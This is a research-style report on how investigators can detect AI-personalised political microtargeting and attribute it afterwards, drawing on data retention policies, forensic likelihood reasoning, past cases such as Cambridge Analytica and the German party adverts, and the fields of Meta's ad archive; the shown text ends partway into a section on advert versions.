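# Detecting AI-personalised political microtargeting after the event and tracing who ran it

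## What has to be shown, and where the evidence lies

Political microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose who receives a political message, or what the message says. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) divides the online form into three steps: a campaign collects personal data, uses it to identify people likely to be susceptible to a certain message, and sends them tailored messages. The aim may be to persuade or mobilise voters, or to confuse them or discourage them from voting.

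Political microtargeting in the United States grew out of door-to-door canvassing, for which parties and their contractors built detailed files on possible voters. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes how online advertising then let campaigns address individuals or niche audiences and adapt the message to them. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica later made the idea notorious. For a long time, though, no campaign could afford to write a separate message for every voter. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a sceptical review of AI's role in elections, identifies this as the constraint that generative AI is supposed to have removed. An AI-personalised message is one whose wording, image or voice a generative model produced for one recipient or a very small group.

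Such a message can reach a voter through a conversation with a chatbot, or a campaign can have a model write it and then send it through ordinary channels. As of July 2025, Simon and Altay knew of no AI or platform company that had announced plans to sell political parties access to voters through chatbots. When a campaign uses ordinary channels, AI cuts the cost of writing but not the cost of reaching people, so somebody still has to pay for delivery. Simon and Altay also doubt that personalised messages persuade much better than generic ones, and they report that most American campaigns in 2024 used AI only for modest tasks such as drafting emails. An investigator does not have to settle whether a message persuaded anyone, since one that changed no votes may still have broken a disclosure rule.

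### Three separate claims

If a voter complains about a text message, an investigator may have to establish that a generative model produced it, that somebody tailored it to the recipient, and that a named party ran the campaign. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

Microtargeting doesn't require AI. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* cites 2017 research showing that almost all Dutch parties had used Facebook's lookalike audiences, which find users who resemble a group the advertiser already knows. Campaigns did not yet have language models to write for them. AI content, in turn, is often the same for everyone who receives it. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), includes examples from the 2024 US election, among them a deepfake in an attack advert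 on X and the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Neither depended on a different version for each voter. Even when a message is clearly tailored, its sender may be unknown. For example, a voter may receive a text that mentions her street, her job and the closure of her local hospital, from a number that nobody can connect to any organisation.

Finding thousands of different versions of a message is weak evidence that AI wrote them, or that they were tailored to their readers, until an investigator knows how the differences arose. A mail merge can produce 50,000 different messages without AI by inserting names and places into a fixed template. A model can also paraphrase one message 50,000 times without any data about its recipients.

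In paid advertising, the advertiser chooses an audience (targeting), but the platform's algorithm helps determine who sees the advert (delivery). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (the TTPA, in full application since October 2025), defines the two separately. According to its preamble, the effect of delivery algorithms can differ from what the sponsor intended. If an advert about pensions reaches mostly people over sixty, the sponsor may have targeted them, or the algorithm may have learned that older users click. This doubt mostly disappears with text messages, because somebody had to supply each phone number.

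The claim about who ran the campaign also has to be broken down by role. The sponsor pays or benefits, the operator runs the campaign, and the vendor supplies the tool or sends the messages. One organisation can fill all these roles. The European Union defines a sponsor as the person at whose request or on whose behalf others prepare or publish an advert, and requires publishers to name whoever paid if that is somebody else. Attribution means linking a message to a model, an account, an operator or a sponsor, and each link needs its own evidence. An investigator who has traced a text to an account at a messaging company still has to find out who was instructing the account holder.

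### From voter file to invoice

An invented example shows where the evidence might lie. An American political committee tries to influence a congressional race by sending each of 50,000 voters an individually written text message in the last ten days before the vote.

The committee starts by buying a voter list and adding commercial data to make a spreadsheet of 50,000 rows, each with a person's name, mobile number, age, voting record and a guess at the issue they care about most. The committee holds this file, and the data vendor keeps a copy of whatever it sold. Either may delete its copy at any time unless a law or contract forbids it. The committee's file is probably the best record for showing that messages were tailored, because an investigator could check whether the message sent to each person matches their guessed issue.

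A short script then turns each row into a prompt, or written instruction to the model, such as "Write a friendly text of under fifty words to a retired nurse of 62 who votes in most elections and worries about the hospital." The company that runs the model receives all 50,000 prompts and keeps them, with the replies, for a short time. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company holds both for up to 30 days by default in the logs it uses to watch for abuse, though customers with special approval can have their content left out. Records of a job this size might last longer, because OpenAI's batch service stores its data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the standard. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores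 for up to seven, but a polite message about a hospital may well not be flagged. If the committee downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computer, no outside company received the prompts.

The script saves every generated text in a new column beside the intended recipient's phone number. The committee or its consultant holds this output file and can delete it at will.

Next the committee uploads the file to a sending service such as Twilio, which passes texts in bulk to the mobile networks. Twilio's customers can see each message, including its wording, for 400 days by default and can retrieve it from an archive after that, according to *SMS and MMS Message and Traffic Storage*, a Twilio help page from before February 2024. The committee can cut the 400 days to as few as seven and switch the archive off, according to Twilio's support pages. It can also delete individual messages,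 though their text may survive in backups for up to 30 days. Another setting, described in Twilio's *Message Redaction*, hides the text and the last four digits of each number even from Twilio's support staff, but the company stores unredacted copies under limited access for compliance purposes.

After the sending service, the next possible source of evidence is the mobile carriers, which keep little message content. *Telco Rules for Subpoenas* (2025), on the industry blog POTs and PANs, reports that US carriers have no specific rule on retaining texts, that AT&T says it stores no message content, and that Verizon says it keeps content for three to five days. A federal rule, reproduced as of January 2025 in FindLaw's *Retention of telephone toll records*, requires carriers to keep billing details for 18 months, but only for toll calls. Carriers generally keep metadata (numbers, dates and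 times) longer than message content. A 2019 FBI presentation obtained by Vice (2021) lists retention periods for call records and similar data of seven years for AT&T, two for T-Mobile and one for Verizon, though these may have changed.

POTs and PANs notes that when the wording of a text message appears in court, it usually comes from the phone of someone who sent or received it. Each of the 50,000 recipients has one message, for as long as they keep it. Showing a pattern takes many messages and some knowledge of the people who received them, because a single message can show only what one person received.

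Payments leave the most durable trail. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in US federal elections. Under its *Recording nonconnected PAC disbursements*, a political committee must record the date, amount, payee and purpose of every payment, and keep a receipt, invoice or cancelled cheque for anything above $200. The purpose can be very brief (the FEC's examples are "dinner expenses" and "postage"), so "text messages" might well be enough, with no mention of AI. The FEC's *Keeping SSF records*, written for committees set up by companies and unions, requires them to keep the papers for three years after filing the relevant report.

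In Europe, vendors must keep records too. The TTPA requires providers of political advertising services to keep, for seven years, details of the advert or campaign, the sums they invoiced, the origin of the money and the identity of the sponsor. The list does not include the use of AI. Because the duty refers to the advertisement "or political advertising campaign", a vendor might also argue that it can keep a record of the campaign instead of all 50,000 texts.

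The evidence that remains depends largely on when investigators ask for it. Suppose the first complaint arrives a week after the election and a legal order for records follows three months later. By then the model provider's default logs have expired, and carriers have long since deleted any copies of the wording. The sending service still has the messages if the committee did not change the settings, and the phones and invoices survive. The evidence about money therefore mostly survives, but the prompts and the voter file, which are the best evidence of AI use and tailoring, survive mainly if the committee under investigation chose to keep them.

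### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Few of these records would settle a claim alone. Forensic scientists measure the strength of an observation with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim were true divided by its probability if a stated alternative were true. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which guides expert witnesses in England and Wales, uses this ratio as the basis for weighing two competing accounts of the same findings.

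An AI detector is a program that estimates from content alone whether a model produced it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector flags 90 of every 100 AI-written texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 human-written ones (its false-positive rate). A flag is then 90/5 = 18 times as probable for an AI-written text as for a human-written one.

A detector that flags 90% of AI-written texts and 5% of human-written ones is 18 times as likely to flag an AI-written text, but the odds that a model wrote a flagged text also depend on the proportion of AI-written texts to begin with. Among 1,000 texts of which a model wrote 10, the detector would flag 9 of those 10 and about 50 of the 990 human ones, so only some 15% of the flagged texts would be AI-written. If a model wrote 500 of the 1,000, the figure would be about 95%. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to treat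 the 18-to-1 ratio as the odds that a model wrote the text, and the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to warn against this in their reports. For political messages, any estimate of the starting proportion is close to guesswork. CSMaP found just 71 examples of AI use for its archive and put the small number down partly to missing platform data, so the archive is a poor guide to how common the practice was.

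The same arithmetic applies to tailoring. Suppose the committee has five themes. If it tailors its texts, 80% of nurses will get the one about the hospital, and if it assigns themes at random, 20% will. One nurse with a hospital text gives a ratio of 4, which is weak evidence of tailoring. Five nurses with hospital texts give 4⁵ = 1,024, provided the cases are independent. If all five live in a town whose hospital is closing, and the committee sent that theme to the whole town, the five texts reflect a single decision about a place and are little evidence that the committee chose texts by job.

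The result also depends on the alternative. A link to the committee's donation page, for example, is far more probable if the committee sent the text than if some unrelated group did. But it is almost no help in telling the committee from a rival impersonating it, since an impersonator would include the link too. An investigator therefore has to name the alternatives before putting a number on the evidence, and to keep similar questions separate. The Forensic Science Regulator separates the source of a trace from the activity that left it, and both from the offence, which is for the court to decide. In the example, the three questions are which account sent the text, who used the account, and whether anyone broke election law.

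The great majority of specialists in forensic inference favour the likelihood ratio, according to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of how to explain the ratio to lay people. The reviewers found that existing research does not establish the best way to explain it. It seems sensible to give a court or an election authority the two probabilities that make up the ratio as well as the ratio itself.

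The table below lists the main kinds of evidence and the claims each can bear on. Three of these kinds of evidence do not appear in the invented example. An ad archive is a searchable public record of adverts, kept by a platform or a public body. A watermark is a statistical signal that a generator places in content as it produces it. Content credentials are signed metadata that state which tool made or edited a file. In the table, "in part" means the evidence helps only alongside another record.

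| Evidence | AI made it | Tailored to the recipient | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter data file | No | Yes | In part |
| Model provider's prompt logs | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Messages from many recipients | In part | Yes | In part |
| AI detector | Yes | No | No |
| Watermark or content credentials | Yes | No | In part |
| Ad archive entry | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Sending service's logs | In part | In part | Yes |
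| Carrier metadata | No | No | In part |
| Payment records | In part | In part | Yes |

Payment records rate "in part" on the first two claims because an invoice can show what a committee bought but seldom how it used the purchase. A model provider's bill from the week the texts were sent would be equally consistent with the committee having a model write all 50,000 texts and with staff using the model to draft emails.

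## What past microtargeting investigations established

Investigators have already had to reconstruct targeted campaigns in which no generative model wrote to individual voters. Four of their inquiries concern Cambridge Analytica, the Russian adverts of 2016, adverts that the European Commission bought on X, and the German parties in the 2021 federal election. The difficulty was in proving that somebody had tailored the messages and that a named party was responsible, since nobody had to prove that AI made them.

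### Cambridge Analytica

SCL, a British group of companies, traded mostly as Cambridge Analytica. Critics accused it of targeting voters in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum with Facebook data taken without the knowledge of most of the people it described. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, began investigating in 2017. In its closing letter to Parliament, dated 2 October 2020, the ICO (2020) called the inquiry one of the largest and most complex that any data protection authority had carried out.

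The ICO could search premises under warrant, and it also received material from Cambridge University, former staff and other regulators. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, as well as paper files and cloud storage. Some of the devices were damaged, and others held encrypted data. The ICO could also order an organisation to hand over information or submit to an audit, but the Liberal Democrats, UKIP, Leave.EU and Eldon Insurance all appealed against these orders. A tribunal dismissed the appeals, but in October 2020 the ICO still had audits to finish because two of the four had appealed again. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

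Since nobody would explain the whole system, the ICO tried to reverse-engineer it from emails, contracts, invoices, code and fragments of data. The trail began with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose personality-quiz app collected data from some 300,000 Facebook users and from those of their friends who had not restricted sharing. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people worldwide. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell the data, or predictions made from it, to SCL, which eventually received material on about 30 million registered US voters.

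Kogan's company and SCL then matched these people, by name, date of birth and location, to the voter files and consumer data that SCL had already bought. Machine-learning models scored each person from the combined records for partisanship and other traits, and SCL used the scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign might target. The models came from free, widely used software. The ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and found that SCL's own staff had doubts.

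SCL's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The ICO's incomplete list of SCL's data sets in September 2015 allows a rough check. A person in every large national set would have had about 4,130 data points: 50 from the voter file, 500 from one group of consumer data vendors, 3,000 from another vendor, 570 Facebook likes and 10 personality measures. At most 30 million people can have had all of these. A person in only the voter file and the first consumer set would have had about 550.

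The ICO could not trace Kogan's data beyond the clusters. It thought the data was probably meant for targeted political advertising and suspected it had been used in the 2016 presidential election. But it could not determine from the digital evidence whether SCL had used the data in any specific part of a campaign, or which data it had used. One reason may be that SCL had added Kogan's data to the larger database, so a single partisanship score could depend on voting records, shopping data and Facebook likes together. To connect the likes to one advert, an investigator would need the version of the model that produced the scores, the data that went into it, and the list of people chosen for that advert. The list alone would show whom SCL had targeted, but not which data had led to their selection.

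The ICO was much firmer about the Brexit referendum. Kogan had given SCL data on registered US voters, so SCL could not have used it to target British ones. The ICO could rule out the allegation from the content of the data, without needing a record of any advert.

SCL had also deleted some of the evidence. In early 2016, its staff ran keyword searches to find and remove Kogan's data. In April 2017, around the time that the director Alexander Nix certified to Facebook that SCL had destroyed all of it, employees ran scripts to delete more from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import". The ICO still found what looked like samples of the data at various stages of processing, and data in the Gmail accounts of people connected to the case, but it could not always tell whether this data had come from Kogan's app. Emails about the deletion also survived, and showed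 staff trying to work out whether they had deleted everything.

Payment records helped investigators trace who ran the adverts. SCL had hired AggregateIQ (AIQ), a Canadian company, to build campaign software and place Facebook adverts for SCL's clients. The ICO found evidence that SCL had directly paid the invoices Facebook issued to AIQ, which is hard to reconcile with AIQ's description of itself as a software developer with an ordinary client. The invoices show that SCL funded the adverts, but not which of the two companies chose the audiences.

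Platform records could also mislead. Facebook initially told the ICO that two Brexit campaigns, Vote Leave and BeLeave, appeared to have used three of the same audiences, which suggested they were sharing data. AIQ, which worked for both, replied that a junior employee had made a mistake when setting up BeLeave's account and corrected it the next day. AIQ was an interested party, but the ICO found no adverts targeted at the shared audiences and concluded that the campaigns had not shared personal data.

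Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty under a settlement, Vote Leave paid £40,000 and Leave.EU paid £15,000. The ICO also prosecuted SCL Elections for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, which by the ICO's account cost the company £18,000. Nix was disqualified from being a company director for seven years. None of these penalties was for sending voters messages tailored with Kogan's data.

### The Russian adverts of 2016

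The ICO had SCL's computers but could not connect the data on them to an advert. By contrast, investigators of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as Americans, had the adverts and the audience settings for each one, because Facebook had kept them.

Ten months after the 2016 US election, Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, reported in *An Update On Information Operations On Facebook* (2017) that about 470 connected fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on about 3,000 adverts between June 2015 and May 2017. Facebook also searched for weaker signs of a Russian origin, such as an American internet address on an account set to Russian, a combination that would also fit a Russian speaker living in the United States. This search found about 2,200 more adverts, costing about $50,000, which the company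 did not attribute to the same operation.

Only Facebook could have assembled this collection. The company gave the adverts to Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, and later that September agreed to give them to Congress. In May 2018 the Democrats on the House intelligence committee published just over 3,500 of them. Each file includes the advert's wording and image, its cost in roubles, and how many times it was shown and clicked. It also lists the locations, ages, languages and interests the buyer targeted.

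Investigators therefore did not have to reconstruct the targeting. They could read, for example, that the buyer of an advert about police violence had asked for users with an interest in the civil rights movement. Facebook's *Hard Questions: Russian Ads Delivered to Congress* (2017) estimated that about 10 million people in the United States had seen at least one of the adverts, that 44% of the showings came before election day, and that about a quarter of the adverts had never reached anyone.

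Two groups of academics went further, using different evidence. Working from the published files, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, showed a selection of the adverts to survey participants who mirrored the US population. Many of the adverts drew very different reactions from people with different political views. The researchers also used Facebook's own advertising tools to estimate the makeup of the chosen audiences, and concluded that the agency had aimed divisive adverts at groups likely to feel aggrieved. These findings are good evidence of the buyer's intention but weaker evidence of who saw the adverts.

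For *The Stealth Media?* (2018), Kim, Hsu and colleagues persuaded 9,519 people to install a tool that recorded the adverts they saw on Facebook, before anyone knew about the Russian adverts. The tool logged five million adverts between 28 September and 8 November 2016. Many of the adverts on divisive issues came from groups that the researchers could not identify and labelled suspicious. One in six of these groups turned out to be Russian, but the researchers could establish this only afterwards, from the names that Facebook had supplied. The volunteers' data showed what the groups were sending and to which states, but not who was behind them.

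Facebook's account data linked the adverts to the agency, and American prosecutors then tried to link the agency to individuals. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three Russian companies. According to the indictment, members of the operation used Americans' stolen identities to open PayPal accounts and paid for adverts through them. No court has tested this evidence at trial. Only one defendant, a company, sent lawyers to fight the case, and the others stayed out of the prosecutors' reach. Prosecutors dropped the charges against that company and a related one in March 2020. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman whom the indictment named as the agency's funder, confirmed much of the link himself in February 2023, when he said that he had founded and run the agency.

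### The European Commission's adverts on X

A foreign operation has every reason to hide. The European Commission advertised under its own name, so the whole dispute was about targeting.

In 2023 the European Commission bought adverts on X in support of a proposed law against online child sexual abuse. Opponents call the law "chat control" because it could lead to the scanning of private messages. According to noyb, a privacy organisation that brings data protection complaints, the Commission wanted to change views in the Netherlands, one of the countries that had doubts about the law. The adverts excluded users whom X associated with keywords such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni", "Vox", "Alternative für Deutschland" and "Christian". The Dutch legal researcher Danny Mekić revealed the exclusions in October 2023, when he published details of the campaign from X's advertising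 records.

The case depends on whether the keywords amount to political targeting, since they do not directly record anyone's political opinions. noyb argued that an advertiser would exclude "brexit" in this context only to avoid people who sympathise with it. A more innocent explanation is possible, because advertisers sometimes exclude contentious subjects to keep their adverts away from angry discussions, but then one would expect the exclusions to cover subjects on the left as well as the right. The six keywords quoted here all fall on one side, but they are a selection, so the full list would be better evidence.

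The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with noyb. In December 2024, about a year after the complaint, it found that the Commission had processed sensitive data about political views without a legal basis. According to noyb, the EDPS treated the Commission as a controller, meaning a party that decides why and how to use personal data, so the Commission was fully liable for the targeting and could not pass responsibility to X. The EDPS issued only a reprimand because the Commission had already stopped. heise online's *Advertising for chat control* reported that the reprimand was for the previous Commission and that noyb published the decision.

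The EDPS did not need to know which Dutch users had seen the adverts, or whether the adverts had changed anyone's mind, because choosing the audience in this way was itself the breach. This made the case much quicker to prove than Cambridge Analytica, where the ICO was trying to find out what had happened to the data after SCL obtained it. noyb had also complained about X to the Dutch data protection authority in 2023, but the EDPS has no jurisdiction over private platforms, so its decision left X's liability open.

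### German parties in the 2021 election

German investigators relied on data from volunteers rather than a seized server or a release from the platform. In April 2021 the satirical television programme ZDF Magazin Royale asked its viewers to install Who Targets Me, a browser extension that logged the political adverts they saw on Facebook and data on how the advertisers had targeted them. The advertising trade site PPC Land reports that the programme had data from 17,451 users by September, when it published its findings two days before the federal election.

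The number of adverts is less certain. PPC Land gives 134,000 but describes them both as advertisements and as political advertisements. That is fewer than eight for each of the 17,451 people over five months, far too few to be every advert they saw on Facebook. They are also unlikely to be 134,000 different political adverts. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) analysed a large collection of political adverts from Meta, Facebook's owner, for the same election, and that collection held just over 80,000. The 134,000 are most plausibly sightings of political adverts, with the same advert sometimes counted for several users, but PPC Land's account does not confirm this.

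The logs showed that every party in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had used microtargeting on Facebook. The liberal FDP was the clearest example. It showed users whom Facebook classed as having "green" interests an advert for climate protection through state limits on carbon dioxide, and showed frequent travellers one opposing "state measures, restrictions, or bans". The federal labour ministry, led by the Social Democrats (SPD), had aimed adverts at people interested in the SPD. The ministry later called this an error.

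Without the volunteers, researchers could see much less. Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, studied the parties' Facebook advertising in the same election. It found adverts shown only to women, for example, but the available data allowed it to analyse targeting only by age and gender. The FDP aimed its two climate adverts at people with different interests, so the adverts would not have stood out in that data.

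A complaint under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) needs a particular person whose rights have been breached, whereas a television programme could report a pattern across thousands of users. In December 2021 noyb (2021) appealed for users of the extension to donate their data, and compared the search for a provable "perfect case" to looking for a needle in a haystack. More than 17,000 people had collected the data in their browsers, but less than three months after the election only about 4,000 still used the extension, and only some of them would have agreed to take part in a case.

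noyb found enough. On 21 March 2023 it filed complaints against the Christian Democrats (CDU), the SPD, the Greens, Die Linke, the AfD and the small Ecological Democratic Party (ÖDP). It argued that Facebook had selected the complainants by assessing their political views, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, and that the parties were responsible as well as the platform. The complaints went to the data protection authorities of Berlin and Bavaria, and the Berlin authority soon opened an inquiry of its own into the FDP.

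Little then happened in public. noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, its log of one of the cases, consists mostly of requests for news, including a reminder in December 2024 with a link to the EDPS decision against the Commission. No authority had decided any of the complaints by the federal election of February 2025. In its first review of the Facebook adverts for that election, noyb found that some parties had moved to proxy targeting, for example by targeting users who liked bands popular on the right instead of users with right-wing views. A proxy makes the evidence more ambiguous, because an interest in a band has more innocent explanations than an interest in a party. The EDPS decision suggests that a proxy does not protect an advertiser whose purpose is clear.

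On 14 October 2026, the Berlin authority found a violation by Die Linke and reprimanded the party. The decision came just over five years after the election and almost three years and seven months after the complaint. The authority also reprimanded the CDU, the SPD and the Greens, as noyb (2026) announced a week later with redacted excerpts from the decisions. Rochel (2026) reports in *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* that the authority found the parties had processed data on people's presumed political opinions without their explicit consent, and that neither the parties nor Meta had told users enough about what was happening to their data.

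The authority imposed no fine and did not ban microtargeting, and its decisions are not yet final. It applied the law as it stood before the TTPA took full effect in October 2025, so the decisions do not show how a regulator would treat the same adverts today.

The AfD's case remains open because the party disputed the authority's right to demand information. In March 2026 a Berlin court ordered the party to answer, but it appealed, and the appeal was still pending in late October. noyb's announcement does not mention the outcome of the complaint against the ÖDP or of the FDP inquiry, although the FDP's climate adverts were the most striking evidence the volunteers had collected.

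### Which records settled the cases

| Case | Most useful record | Who held it | Time taken | What investigators did not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Emails, contracts, code and remains of databases | The company | About three years from the start of the inquiry | That any campaign used the harvested data |
| Internet Research Agency | Adverts with audience settings and account details | Facebook | Ten months from the election to Facebook's announcement | Individual guilt, since no trial took place |
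| European Commission | Excluded keywords | X | About a year from complaint to decision | Who saw the adverts |
| German parties | Volunteers' logs of adverts and targeting data | The recipients | Over three and a half years from complaint to the first decisions | The case against the AfD |

In the cases that established tailoring, the advertiser had to choose an audience from Facebook's or X's menus, so the choice existed as a written setting that somebody could disclose or log. At SCL, much of the selection took place inside the company's own database and models, and the ICO could not connect it to any advert even with 700 terabytes of material.

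A campaign that generates its messages one by one would leave evidence more like SCL's. If it bought adverts on a platform, the audience settings would remain, but they might be as broad as "adults in Ohio". The tailoring would happen in the prompt, which those settings don't record, and the campaign could delete its own copy of the prompt with a script, as SCL did with Kogan's data.

Comparing the messages would also be harder. Journalists could spot the FDP's contradiction because two fixed adverts had gone to two labelled audiences, and many volunteers could have received either one. If each volunteer had received a different text, the programme could not have simply compared two adverts. It would have had to sort thousands of texts by their position on climate policy, collect data on the recipients, and test whether the two were related. Survey researchers would face the same problem.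 Ribeiro and colleagues could show the same Russian advert to many people and compare their reactions, but an advert written for one person would have to represent thousands of others that nobody in the survey had seen.

Delay would also do more damage. noyb filed its German complaints 18 months after the election, and Facebook announced the Russian adverts ten months after the vote. Even the complaint about the Commission, by far the fastest of the four cases, came more than a month after the adverts ran. By default, a model provider's logs of the prompts would have expired before investigators in any of these cases could have requested them. The Russian adverts survived because Facebook kept its advertisers' records for years.

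Using a model to write the adverts would not make the money harder to follow. SCL's payment of AIQ's Facebook invoices would have been just as informative, and a campaign that uses a commercial model creates one more account with a name and payment method attached. The legal argument that succeeded in Berlin would also apply, because it concerned the use of people's presumed political opinions, not the wording of the adverts. A party that puts a voter's presumed opinions into a prompt is processing the same kind of data. To prove this, though, the authority would need the party's own files, and the AfD has so far spent years resisting a demand for information about adverts that volunteers had already recorded.

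## What platform ad archives record and leave out

Congress could read the audience settings of the Russian adverts because Facebook agreed to hand them over. On 24 May 2018 Facebook opened a public archive of political adverts, the Ad Library, after members of Congress proposed a law requiring such records. The law never passed, according to Axios' *Meta to start removing expired ads from political ad archive*, so Meta largely decides what the American archive contains. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to keep an archive of all their adverts, political or not.

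These archives are an obvious place to start because anyone can search them without a warrant. Meta (2026) counted more than 18 million American entries in its archive in February. Meta keeps each entry for seven years and began removing the oldest in May 2025. Adverts from the 2018 midterm elections have passed that limit, and those from the 2020 presidential race will pass it during 2027.

### The fields of a Meta entry

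Meta's *Archived Ad*, a guide for people who download entries in bulk, lists the fields. The table covers the main fields for an American political advert. An impression is one showing of the advert.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Page | The name and number of the Facebook page that ran the advert |
| Funding line | The person, company or other body that paid, as named by the buyer |
| Text and image | The wording, headlines and link text, with a link to a copy of the advert |
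| Dates | When somebody created the advert, to the second, and when it was due to start and stop running |
| Spend | A range, from under 100 to over 1 million in the buyer's currency |
| Impressions | A range, from under 1,000 to over 1 million |
| Estimated audience size | Roughly how many accounts fit the advertiser's targeting and placement choices |
| Age and gender | The share of the accounts reached in each of six age bands, and by gender |
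| Region | The share of the accounts reached in each state |

The funding line can help trace an ad's sponsor but doesn't prove who it is. Meta requires political advertisers to confirm their identity and location before they can add a funding line, so it should hold a real person's details. But that person may work for a consultancy, and the line may name an obscure committee.

The figures for age, gender and region show who saw an advert, not whom the advertiser targeted. For this reason, *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (Brady and Islam, 2025) uses the term "delivery patterns" when analysing who saw the 8,047 American political adverts it collected from October 2024.

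Delivery can still be good evidence of targeting if it has a sharp cutoff. If an advert has 400,000 impressions and reached nobody under 45, the advertiser almost certainly set an age limit, whereas the algorithm could have produced an audience that was 70% over 45 on its own. The cutoff can also be geographical. According to Axios, Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign ran pro-Israel adverts for voters in Pennsylvania and adverts about the devastation in Gaza for voters in Michigan. A regional breakdown confined to one state points to a decision by the campaign, because an algorithm free to choose from the whole country would be very unlikely to stop at a state border.

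Most microtargeting would leave no such edge, because the entry has no field for interests, occupation or uploaded lists of voters. The FDP's climate adverts in 2021, which went to people with different interests, would look alike in these fields except for their wording. The estimated audience size is useful because it depends on what the advertiser chose. A very small estimate shows that the advertiser targeted narrowly, but not which trait they used.

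Meta's entries for adverts in the EU and the United Kingdom, and for political adverts in Brazil, include the ages, genders and locations that the advertiser selected. Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU in October 2025, as *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025) announced. The United Kingdom and Brazil are now the main places where anyone can compare the chosen and actual audiences for a political advert. American entries include only the actual audience.

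### Meta's separate targeting data

Since 2022, Meta has published a public summary of how each page targeted its political adverts over the last 7, 30 or 90 days, separate from the entries for individual adverts. It gives the number of adverts and the share of spending that used each kind of targeting. The summary covers the page as a whole, so it might show that a committee spent 40% of its money on adverts aimed at uploaded lists, but not which adverts those were. If an investigator first looks more than 90 days after the election, the summary no longer covers the campaign, so somebody has to save it in time.

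A restricted dataset for researchers records the targeting choices for each political advert on Facebook and Instagram since 3 August 2020, in more than 200 countries, according to Meta's *Citations*. Meta updates it on the first of each month with adverts published up to the 21st of the month before. Targeting data for an advert published on 22 October 2026 would therefore not arrive until 1 December, four weeks after the American midterm elections of 3 November.

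Few people can use it, because Meta's *Get access* limits applications to universities and to non-profit institutions that do scientific or public-interest research. A newspaper or an election authority would struggle to qualify. Approved researchers work in an environment that Meta controls, and they may publish tables, graphs and analysis but no confidential information. Meta paused applications on 19 December 2025, and its notice of the pause was still in place on 25 August 2026, ten weeks before the midterms.

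Even researchers with access see less than the ICO was looking for at SCL. Meta's dataset records whether an advertiser used a custom audience (a list of people that the advertiser supplies) or a lookalike audience based on one. A "true" in that column shows that somebody chose recipients from a list, but the dataset doesn't include the list or the reasons for putting people on it. Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* explains that for adverts created before November 2021, the column may read "false" because the advertiser later deleted the audience. This affected fewer than 15% of the adverts in the February 2021 release. An advertiser could therefore remove evidence of targeting from the dataset by tidying up its account, without necessarily intending to.

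### What the AI disclosure covers

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires political advertisers to disclose certain uses of AI. The rule covers photorealistic images and video, and realistic-sounding audio, that the advertiser created or edited with another company's generative tools. The content must also mislead in a particular way, for instance by showing a real person doing something they did not do, or a realistic event that never happened. The rule does not cover text, so a campaign could have a model write every word of its adverts without having to disclose it, although text is the easiest thing to personalise.

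Meta's rule used to cover any media that had been "digitally created or altered". Meta recently replaced that wording with the phrase about third-party generative tools, in the same revision that announced automatic detection of such tools from 1 June 2026. The rule no longer seems to cover advertisers who splice footage with ordinary editing software.

Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative advertising tools in November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported. The bar was still in force when Meta later offered the tools, including some that write text, to more advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools—and removing disclosures*. Meta's current policy on political adverts does not mention the bar, but its disclosure rule covers only outside tools, which would make sense if the bar were still enforced. Google also promotes its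 generative tools for commercial campaigns but excludes political ones, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Where a platform enforces such a bar, the prompts for an AI-written political advert are held by another company or on the campaign's own computer, so a legal order served on the platform will not produce them.

When an advertiser discloses the use of AI, Meta adds a notice to the advert and its Ad Library entry, but Meta's list of downloadable fields does not include the notice. Researchers can look for it by opening individual entries, but they cannot filter the archive's 18 million entries to find all those that have one.

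Automatic detection adds little for later investigators. It looks for signals that generating tools leave in a file under industry standards, and Meta (2025) puts the resulting "AI info" label in the advert's "About this ad" menu. In its announcements, Meta mentions the Ad Library only in connection with what advertisers disclose, so someone who finds an advert in the archive months later may not see a label that the original viewers could have seen. A label is fairly strong evidence that a model produced or edited the image or sound, but a missing label is only weak evidence that none did, because advertisers can fail to disclose AI use, files can lose their signals, and neither disclosure nor detection applies to text.

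### Five thousand versions of one advert

The text field in a Meta entry is a list because one advert can run in several versions, so a campaign with many variants will leave quite different records depending on how the buyer sets it up.

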